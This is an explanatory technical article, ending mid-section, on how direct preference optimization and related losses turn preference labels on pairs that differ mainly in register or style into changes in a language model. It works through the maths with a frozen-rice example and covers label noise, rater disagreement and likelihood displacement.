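# What preference optimization learns from pairs that differ only in register or style

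## Preference labels, register and what a label can carry

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model so that responses like the favoured ones become more probable. The two responses usually differ in several ways, such as accuracy, length and politeness, but sometimes they give nearly the same information and differ mainly in wording.

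Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One response reads, "Yes. Cooked rice keeps in the freezer for approximately one month, provided that one cools it promptly and stores it in an airtight container." The other reads, "Yep! Cool it down fast, stick it in an airtight tub, and it'll keep in the freezer for about a month." Both give the same correct advice, and a rater picks the formal one.

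When a rater prefers the more formal of two responses, it is not obvious what a model should learn. Most people may prefer formal answers, this rater may prefer them when others don't, or the rater may have been tired and clicked on the left. The training data look the same in every case, with a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the rater chose.

### How a choice becomes training

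Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers start with a model already trained on example answers, sample two responses to each prompt, and ask human labelers which one they prefer. The two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected, form a preference pair.

Labelers often rank more than two responses at a time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, they ranked between four and nine. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six, all from one person in one sitting, so a labeler's taste in wording can enter the data many times from a single prompt. The rater can also be a model. For UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 score the responses, and developers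 build pairs from the scores.

To turn choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each response a score $r$, and the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

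The older way to use this model has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and a response. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, and the loss shrinks as the margin grows.

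In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Developers subtract from the score a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a setting called beta ($\beta$) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the current and starting models spread probability over possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may settle on a few high-scoring answers.

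DPO, or direct preference optimization, gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from a known result. The model that best balances reward against the penalty has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the probability that the starting model gave to a response, multiply it by an exponential of the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

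$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(x, y_w) - \beta\, h(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

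where

$$h(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$. The weights that training adjusts are $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. On a logarithmic scale, $h$ measures how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. The difference inside the inner brackets is a margin, as in the reward model's loss, but the scores come from the language model itself.

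Beta sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the formal rice answer and halved that of the casual one. With beta at 0.5, the margin is 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% preference for the formal answer. With beta at 0.1, the same change gives a margin of only 0.14, or 53%. A smaller beta therefore allows larger changes, because the model has to move much further to reach the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

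Neither loss has a term for the rater's reasons. Any difference between the two texts that helps predict the label can lower the loss. In the rice answers, the obvious candidates are "provided that", "Yep" and the exclamation mark.

### Register, style and dialect

A register is the variety of language that suits a situation. A solicitor's letter and a text message to a friend have different registers, even when the same person writes both. Style means habits of wording, tone and layout that vary within a register or between writers. One solicitor may write a letter in long sentences with semicolons, while another may write the same letter as numbered points. A dialect is a variety tied to a group of speakers. A Scottish solicitor may write "outwith office hours" where an English one writes "outside office hours", but both phrases are equally formal.

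Research on language models uses these words more loosely. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, note that the field applies "style" to general attributes of a text, including formality and sentiment, although formality is closer to register and sentiment is arguably a matter of content. By their distinction, the rice answers differ mostly in register. Here, "style-only pair" is a convenient term for any preference pair whose responses have nearly the same content but differ in register, tone, phrasing or layout.

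Rewording almost always changes the content a little. The formal rice answer makes the month conditional on quick cooling and an airtight container. The casual one lists the same steps but leaves the reader to infer the condition, which a strict reader would call a difference in substance. One workable test is whether each text implies the other, and Yang and Carpuat score their rewrites with an automatic measure of this sort. They describe the trade-off between changing the style strongly and keeping the meaning as the core challenge of the task, which suggests that pairs differing only in style are hard to produce.

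Depending on the situation, a difference in register can also be a difference in quality. In the linguistic account that Yang and Carpuat draw on, the features of a register occur because they suit the setting and the purpose. If the user had asked for a notice to hang in a restaurant kitchen, "Yep!" would be a mistake. Some sociolinguists go further and treat register as part of what a message means. So a rater may prefer the formal answer because it fits the request better, but nobody can tell from the label alone.

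### Shared bias, personal taste and noise

Setting aside real differences in content or fit, a label on a style-only pair can reflect a shared stylistic bias, an annotator idiosyncrasy, or label noise. A shared stylistic bias is a lean towards a style that most raters share. An annotator idiosyncrasy is one rater's stable taste that the others do not share. Label noise is variation that the same rater would not repeat, such as a misclick or a random choice between answers that seemed equal. We should expect different results from each when someone labels the pair a second time.

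| What the label carries | The same rater labels the pair again | Another rater labels it | Average over many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stylistic bias | Same choice | Usually the same choice | Leans towards one style |
| Annotator idiosyncrasy | Same choice | Agreement at chance level, if tastes split evenly | About even, if tastes split evenly |
| Label noise | Agreement at chance level | Agreement at chance level | About even |

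Real labels mix these pure cases, and the mixture can be hard to separate. Suppose 70% of labels favour the formal rice answer. In one population, every rater has the same mild preference and picks the formal answer seven times in ten. In another, seven raters in ten always pick it and the other three never do. Bradley-Terry assigns the same score difference to both, about 0.85, and two raters chosen at random agree 58% of the time in both. We can tell the populations apart only by having the same raters label the pair again. Raters with the mild preference match their own earlier label 58% of the time, while those with fixed tastes always match theirs.

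Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they lack this information. In their survey of preference-learning methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a stronger result. When raters vary, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A second label would separate the two simple populations above, but it would not recover the full spread of tastes in a real workforce.

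Repeat labels can also make a rater look more consistent than he is. This happens if he remembers the pair, or if he always favours the answer on the left and the order stays the same between showings. To avoid this position bias, Cui and colleagues randomly switched the order of responses when they had GPT-4 compare finished models.

If GPT-4 labels every pair, its idiosyncrasies are hard to distinguish from shared bias, because they affect all the data and there are no labels from a second rater for comparison. In building *UltraFeedback*, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 written standards for each score and had it rate four responses to a prompt together, partly to reduce randomness. These steps address noise but do much less about a taste that GPT-4 applies every time. The researchers also warn that language models used as judges may favour certain positions, lengths and styles. Finding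 out whether people share such a taste, and so whether it counts as shared bias, requires human labels. Measured rates of agreement between raters are the obvious place to start.

### How common near-equal pairs are

A tie is a pair whose responses are equally good. A style-only pair is often a tie, but the responses in a tie can also differ in content. For example, a limerick and a sonnet may be equally good answers to a request for a poem and share no content.

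Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie, so two equal responses each get a 50% chance of winning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a 1967 proposal by Rao and Kupper, who reasoned that a judge cannot perceive very small differences and will declare a tie when the difference falls below some threshold $\alpha$. The probability that A wins becomes $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$, the probability that B wins becomes $\sigma(r_B - r_A - \alpha)$, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Without a tie option, a rater who sees no difference still has to pick one response, and the dataset records that choice as a preference.

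GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counted these ties and found 17.0% of 383,000 pairs. That total fits the size of the dataset, which has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, making six pairs per prompt and 383,802 in all. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same approximate figure in its introduction to motivate its method, but does not show the count there.

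The share depends on the version of the data. Guo and colleagues found 12.1% in the "binarized" subset, which many projects use for training. In a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, people declared a tie in 29.4% of cases. The prompts and models differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that humans declare more ties than AI raters, but Cui and colleagues also noticed that their human labelers gave more ties than GPT-4 when both judged the same responses.

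Two responses with the same overall score can still differ in content, so the 17% figure doesn't measure the share of style-only pairs in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and an overall score combines such ratings. With a plain average, a response rated 5, 3, 4 and 4 ties with one rated 4 throughout, though one may contain an error that the other avoids. Two bad answers can also tie when they are wrong about different things. Tied responses are likely to differ in content because Cui and colleagues wanted dissimilar responses. They drew the four for each prompt from a pool of 17 models and gave the models varying instructions about how to behave.

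Guo and colleagues print one tied pair that differs almost only in style. The question is what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both responses name ballet and call her a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet in London. GPT-4 scored each 8.5. Guo and colleagues describe the difference as one of narrative order and text format, but one response also ends with a statement of 95% confidence, which adds a little content. The dataset marks that response as chosen. DPO would treat this label the same way as one on a pair with a right answer and a wrong answer.

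The count can also miss style-only pairs. If GPT-4 rates formal wording higher, it may score the two rice answers 8.5 and 7.5, which excludes the pair from the 17% even though the content is the same. The true share of style-only pairs could therefore be higher or lower than 17%. The figure does show that small or absent differences in rated quality are common in a dataset that many researchers train on.

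Not all such pairs reach training, because some developers filter them out. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO for Llama 3, while Alibaba sampled several responses for Qwen2 and kept only the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The second kind of filter removes a near-equal pair only if the reward model gives both responses similar scores. A reward model with a strong bias towards formal wording could score one of the two rice answers highest and the other lowest, and the pair would then enter training as a clear preference.

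## What the training loss does with a label about style

DPO can turn a slight preference among raters into a much larger change in the model. Suppose 52.4% of raters prefer the formal rice answer, a figure taken from an experiment on word preferences described in a later section. At the optimum, the margin matches the raters' share, and beta determines how large a change in the model that margin represents, so the trained model won't necessarily give the formal answer about 52.4% of the time.

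### From a small majority to a large shift

Call the formal answer A and the casual one B, and suppose that many raters label the pair and a share $p$ of them prefer A. Write $m$ for the margin, $\beta\,[h(A) - h(B)]$. The average loss on the pair is

$$L(m) = -\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$. Solving for the margin gives $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, or logit, of $p$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for any set of pairs and describe it as a standard property of the logistic loss. Dividing by beta gives the change in the language model:

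$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} = \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, derive the corresponding formula for any number of responses, with computer-checked proofs.

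A preference rate of 52.4% has a logit of 0.096. At a beta of 0.1, the odds against the casual answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6, so a model that began at 50:50 ends at about 72:28. At a beta of 0.01, they rise by a factor of about 15,000, and the model almost never gives the casual answer.

| Raters who prefer the formal answer | Model's share of formal answers, beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
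|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 52.4% | 55% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 62% | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

(Each model starts at 50:50, and the shares count only these two answers.)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% preference is weak, corresponding to a score difference of only about 0.1. But when beta is 0.01, that difference can cause a very large drift from the starting model.

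Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model lead to the same ideal model whenever Bradley-Terry fits the preferences. Bradley-Terry always fits when there are only two responses and the preference between them isn't unanimous.

Repeated training compounds the effect. If developers run DPO again on similar labels, with the trained model as the new reference, the model moves from 72:28 to about 87:13, although raters still prefer the favored style 52.4% of the time.

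All these figures assume that training reaches the optimum, that there are enough labels to pin down $p$, and that nothing else constrains the model. Real runs meet none of these conditions exactly. Developers stop training early, and a run may end well short of the lowest loss. The same weights produce the rice answers and every other response. Holliday and colleagues leave such links between responses out of their analysis to study how DPO combines votes. The formula also fixes only the ratio between two texts, so both can become rarer while the ratio moves as it should.

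### One label per pair

Each pair usually has a single label, so the observed share of labels favoring either response is 0% or 100%. The logit of 100% is infinite, so widening the margin always lowers the loss a little further.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticize DPO because, if everyone prefers A to B, the optimal model never produces B, however strong the penalty meant to keep it near its starting point. They point out that a small sample can create the same situation by accident. If the true preference for A is 80%, three raters will still agree unanimously 52% of the time, and a sample with only one rater is always unanimous.

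*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* also suggests why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suffers less from this problem than DPO. In theory, a reward model trained on the same labels should also give infinite scores, but developers regularise it, so it underfits and its scores stay moderate. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

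Their alternative is IPO, or identity preference optimization, which gives the margin a finite target. For each pair, the loss is

$$\Big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $\tau$ does the job of beta. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the target is 5, so a single label multiplies the odds by $e^5$, about 148, and going further raises the loss. With many labels the best value is $(p - \tfrac12)/\tau$. A 52.4% lean then multiplies the odds by about 1.3, compared with 2.6 for DPO at the same numerical setting.

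In practice, the results have been less clear. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on human and GPT-4 Turbo preferences. On the human labels, DPO's final training loss was 0.031, which means the model typically gave the recorded choice a probability of 97%. Human raters are unlikely to be that consistent, so the model had probably fitted a good deal of noise. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.00625 raised the final loss to 0.219, a probability of about 80%, and raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of questions graded by GPT-4, from 6.72 to 7.18 out of 10. The loss can end higher even though a smaller beta allows larger changes, because a run of fixed length can end before the model makes them. IPO scored 7.11 after similar tuning, so its theoretical advantage brought no visible gain.

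### Memorising a pair and learning a style

Training can lower the loss on the rice pair by making that exact formal answer more probable or by making formal wording more probable everywhere. Only the second change would affect answers to questions about other topics.

Suppose 10,000 pairs each contrast a formal answer with a casual one, and 5,240 labels favour the formal answer. A weight change that favours formal wording in general lowers the loss on 5,240 pairs and raises it on 4,760, a net gain of 480 pairs. A change that favours one particular text helps on only one pair. We should therefore expect the general preference for formal wording to grow early, when every pair still has a similar influence on the weights. If the model could learn nothing else about these pairs, it would settle at the 52.4% solution above, even though each pair has only one label.

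A large model can also memorize the individual pairs. With enough passes through the data, it can favor the recorded choice by a wide margin in all 10,000 pairs, including the 4,760 where the rater went against the trend. How much of the final change reflects style rather than memorization depends on the model's size, the number of passes and the variety of the prompts, and cannot be calculated from the formula.

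There is some direct evidence that training on one pair affects other responses. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair made the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable, which the paper calls "semantic spillover", while unrelated responses barely changed. The experiment concerned similarity of meaning, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how far a preference for a register spreads.

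### What coin flips teach

Suppose the raters have no preference and click at random. In 1,000 formal-casual pairs, the formal side will rarely win exactly 500. The standard deviation of its share is $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or about 1.6 percentage points. A lean of that size has a logit of 0.063, and at a beta of 0.1 it multiplies the odds by about 1.9. So a model trained to the optimum on meaningless labels could become noticeably more formal or casual.

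Using 100,000 pairs fixes this problem by reducing the standard deviation to 0.16 points and the factor to about 1.07. The same calculation shows that a small but real preference is hard to recognise from few pairs. A 52.4% share is fifteen standard deviations from even on 100,000 pairs but only one and a half on 1,000, where chance alone often produces a gap that large.

Responses also differ in many stylistic features at once. Suppose 1,000 randomly labelled pairs vary independently in a hundred features. For about five of those features, the labels will favour one version by more than three percentage points over an even split by chance, which is enough to multiply the odds of that version by about 3.5. A developer who looks through the trained model for changes in style will find those five, and may well invent rater preferences to explain them.

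Noise on top of a real preference dilutes it. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, an underlying share $p$ shows up in the data as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, take as the starting point for their own loss. The observed share moves towards 50% as flips become more common, and reaches it when $\varepsilon$ is one half. Random flips below that rate never reverse the majority in a large sample.

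Devanathan and colleagues swapped chosen and rejected responses at random and found that this did almost no harm. With GPT-4 Turbo labels, the MT-Bench score was 6.99 on clean data, 7.08 with half the labels flipped and 6.98 with three-quarters flipped. The starting model scored 6.75. At a 50% flip rate, the labels carry no information about which response was better, so the gain over the starting model can't have come from the preferences. It may have come from extra training on that kind of text or from chance variation in the grading. Either way, an overall score like this is too coarse to show what a model learned from its labels.

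Accuracy on held-out pairs is more sensitive to flipped labels. Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback and measured how often the model's implicit score was higher for the right response in clean pairs. For Pythia-1B, a small open model, DPO's accuracy fell from 68% with no added flips to 52% with 40% of labels flipped. However, a separate model chose which labels to flip based on properties of the pair such as length, so the errors were not random and the language model could learn their pattern.

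### Why pooled labels hide their source

Suppose every rater picks the formal answer 80% of the time, and then misclicks or data errors flip 30% of the labels. The formal share in the data is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 62%. Now suppose there are no errors but two kinds of rater: 70% of raters pick the formal answer 80% of the time, and the other 30% pick it 20% of the time. The calculation is the same, so the formal share is again 62%.

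If 62% of labels favor the formal answer over the casual one, each annotator may choose it 62% of the time, or 62% of annotators may always choose it while the rest never do. DPO has the same optimum in both cases. At a beta of 0.1, that optimum multiplies the odds of the formal answer over the casual one by about 134, relative to the reference model. Collecting more anonymous labels makes the 62% estimate more precise, but it can't distinguish between the two cases.

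As in the earlier example where 70% of labels favoured the formal answer, repeated labels from known raters can help distinguish random error from two groups of raters. Two different raters agree 53% of the time in both cases. A rater matches their own earlier label 53% of the time if the cause is random error, and 68% of the time if there are two groups. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists change within one annotator over time among the sources of uncertainty that more data is unlikely to remove. Such change would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

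A developer can measure how much raters differ without showing anyone the same pair twice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that the same person gave on two different pairs. With many such examples, the method trains a model to predict how often one rater would make a given combination of choices, then gives the model the same pair as both inputs. In the two-group example, the chance that one rater picks the formal answer both times is 46%. If all raters were alike, it would be $0.62^2$, or 38%. The excess measures how much the raters differ. The method needs an identifier for each rater, which a developer can easily record during labeling but can't easily reconstruct later.

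### Losses that allow for noise

Researchers have proposed many versions of DPO for unreliable labels. *PORT* (2026) sorts them by whether they soften the labels, filter out suspect pairs or give such pairs less weight. On a style-only pair, the choice of method can matter more than the labels.

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, is a softening method from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses $\varepsilon$. The margin for a single label then has a finite target, $\text{logit}(1-\varepsilon)$. Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, tries to undo the flips instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives its loss as

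$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The subtracted term is the loss with the labels swapped. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels are random, so the denominator is zero and no correction can recover the preference. At lower rates, the formula recovers the original share. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, it turns the observed 62% back into 80%.

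The next table gives the ideal change in the odds of the formal answer under each loss, with $\beta$ (or $\tau$) at 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.3.

| Loss | One label for the formal answer | Many labels, 62% for the formal answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 134 times |
| cDPO | 4,800 times | 7 times |
| rDPO | no limit | 1,000,000 times |
| IPO | 148 times | 3 times |

If the 62% came from a shared preference and random errors, rDPO correctly adjusts for the errors, and the other methods underestimate the preference. If it came from two groups with different tastes, rDPO mistakes the minority's taste for labeling error and removes it. The labels are identical in both cases, so the result depends on which one the developer assumes.

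The gradients for single labels show a similar pattern. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the weight that DPO gives a pair, so the update reverses once the model is confident enough in the label for DPO's weight to fall below $\varepsilon$. rDPO instead adds a constant to the weight, so the update never shrinks to zero.

Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from response length, how predictable the text is to the model, and the model's margin. At a 40% flip rate, it kept 71% accuracy on UltraFeedback, while DPO fell to 52%. The estimator used only length in these tests, yet its estimates closely followed the true flip probabilities. This is impressive when the flips are errors. But if some raters prefer shorter answers, their labels will also follow length, and nothing in the method distinguishes that preference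 from labeling errors.

Label errors that follow a pattern can also undermine a method designed for noisy labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that create a bias towards shorter responses. When at least 20% of labels were flipped to create this bias, Dr.DPO, a reweighting method, did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins, and its performance declined more gradually.

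Some recent methods add a third possibility to correct and flipped. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates for each pair the probability that the label is clean, that it is flipped and that the pair is a tie. It did better than the other methods in its tests at random flip rates from 5% to 30%. For style-only pairs the tie category is a more natural fit than "flipped", since a label can only be wrong if there was a right answer. (A later section covers training on ties with balanced labels.)

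### What training does with raters who disagree

If the raters really do disagree, training a single model still has to combine their tastes somehow. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was. They show that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

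Borda count gives little extra weight to strong preferences. A rater who can't stand "Yep!" and one who finds it slightly irritating may both choose the other answer, and each adds one label. Averaging the raters' scores would give the first rater more influence. In an example from the same paper, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and preference learning gives their interest too little weight.

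In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size differ over summary length. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either, so DPO ranks them first. The same could easily happen with register. If one group likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, training could favour an intermediate tone that few raters feel strongly about.

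The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO prefers. In survey data from the Pew Research Center, they found that a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions. This matters for style because a neutral answer may win against very casual alternatives and lose against slightly formal ones.

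With three or more versions, Bradley-Terry also requires the log-odds to add up. If formal beats neutral 60% of the time and neutral beats casual 60% of the time, formal must beat casual 69% of the time. A mixed population's preferences need not follow this rule. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model does not remove this mismatch, because the mismatch comes from giving each response one score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that training then finds the closest set of preferences that fits such scores.

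Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can recover the average reward, or even the ranking by average reward, from anonymous labels. They then consider a richer dataset, in which every type of rater labels every pair. A direct loss can find the right model from this data, but with more than three types it must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. That restriction is severe for style-only pairs, because one would expect raters to disagree on them. Even three raters choosing at random would agree on only a quarter of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues suggest instead training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabeling the data, which requires more training and storage.

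One experiment tested the consensus approach on Llama-3-8B, using conversations relabelled by three simulated raters who preferred long, short and medium texts. Ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and training on consensus labels raised this to 71.7%. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. The gains are modest, and the simulated preferences are far simpler and more consistent than those of real people. Still, the experiment shows that a loss designed for one kind of rater discards information when raters prefer different lengths.

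### When the two texts are nearly the same

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, so training can increase that ratio while making both responses less probable. This seems especially likely when the two responses are similar.

The reason is visible in one training step. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the directions in which the weights should move to make A and B more probable. A step on a pair where A is the chosen response moves the weights along $g_A - g_B$. For a small step, the log-probability of A changes in proportion to

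$$\lVert g_A \rVert^2 - g_A \cdot g_B$$

The subtracted term measures how much the two directions overlap. When A and B have nothing in common, it is about zero and A becomes more probable. When they are similar, lowering B's probability also lowers A's, and if the overlap is larger than $\lVert g_A \rVert^2$, the chosen response A becomes less probable overall. The training loss keeps falling even then, because the margin grows in proportion to $\lVert g_A - g_B \rVert^2$, which can't be negative.

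Pal and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2024 and proposed a correction, DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, write the loss for a pair as

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -h(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

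Suppose beta is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 2.5. Training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth. The ordinary DPO loss falls, because the margin, scaled by beta, rises from 0 to 0.07. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty for the drop in the chosen response's probability. On the same scale the penalty is 0.09, which is more than the margin, so the DPO-Positive loss is higher than before training.

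Ociepa and colleagues used DPO-Positive on about 72,000 pairs to train Bielik, a Polish language model. Their main aim was a consistent style, including dialogue formatting, headings and bullet points. They discarded pairs whose quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, differed by less than two points. They report no direct comparison that isolates the penalty's effect, so this example shows that developers use DPO-Positive to teach style but provides little evidence of how much it helps.

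Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and asked where the lost probability goes. In the simplest form of the problem, each prompt contained a statement and the model replied with one token saying whether it agreed. They used DPO to train on a single prompt with a single pair of replies.

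In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", a pair that differs almost only in style. The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, averaged over ten runs. Some of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "sure", but "Maybe", "No" and "Never" also became more likely. In another experiment, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while forms of "Yes", the opposite of both responses, became more likely.

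Their explanation concerns the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens. Training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. In a toy example, the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for tone, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "Sure" at (0.8, 0.3) and "No" at (−1, 0). If "Sure" is chosen over "Yes", the difference is (−0.2, 0.3). Subtraction has cancelled what the two words share, and the small remainder happens to point away from agreement. A step in that direction changes the score of "Sure" by −0.07, "Yes" by −0.20 and "No" by +0.20. "Sure" gains on "Yes", as intended, but "No" gains the most.

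For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use a similarity measure called the CHES score. They sum the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The score has the same form as the expression above with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. In UltraFeedback and another dataset, it identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on shared words did not. Responses that differ only in style have nearly the same content, but that alone may not give them a high CHES score, which depends on the model and has to be measured.

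In one experiment, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response.

Later work has added other contributing causes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the shape of the logarithm. Cutting a rejected response's probability from 1% to 0.1% widens the log-ratio by 2.3 and frees less than one percentage point of probability. Raising the chosen response's probability from 1% to 10% has the same effect on the ratio but requires nine points, so training can act mainly on the rejected response. In tests on a small model, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both responses could become less likely while probability gathered on outputs the model already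 favoured. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks a remedy by changing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a separate method for pairs with small margins.

Displacement doesn't always prevent a model from learning a style. If the formal rice answer loses probability to other formal answers with the same advice, the model has still become more formal, and Razin and colleagues would count this as benign. A developer has to read what the trained model writes to check this, because the margin on the training pairs looks the same when the probability has moved to answers with bad advice.

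## Style that goes along with quality, and training on tied pairs

A model can learn to prefer a style even if none of its raters prefer it. In some datasets, better answers tend to be more formal, perhaps because stronger models write more formally. A rater who cares only about accuracy will then pick the more formal answer more often, so formality will help predict the labels.

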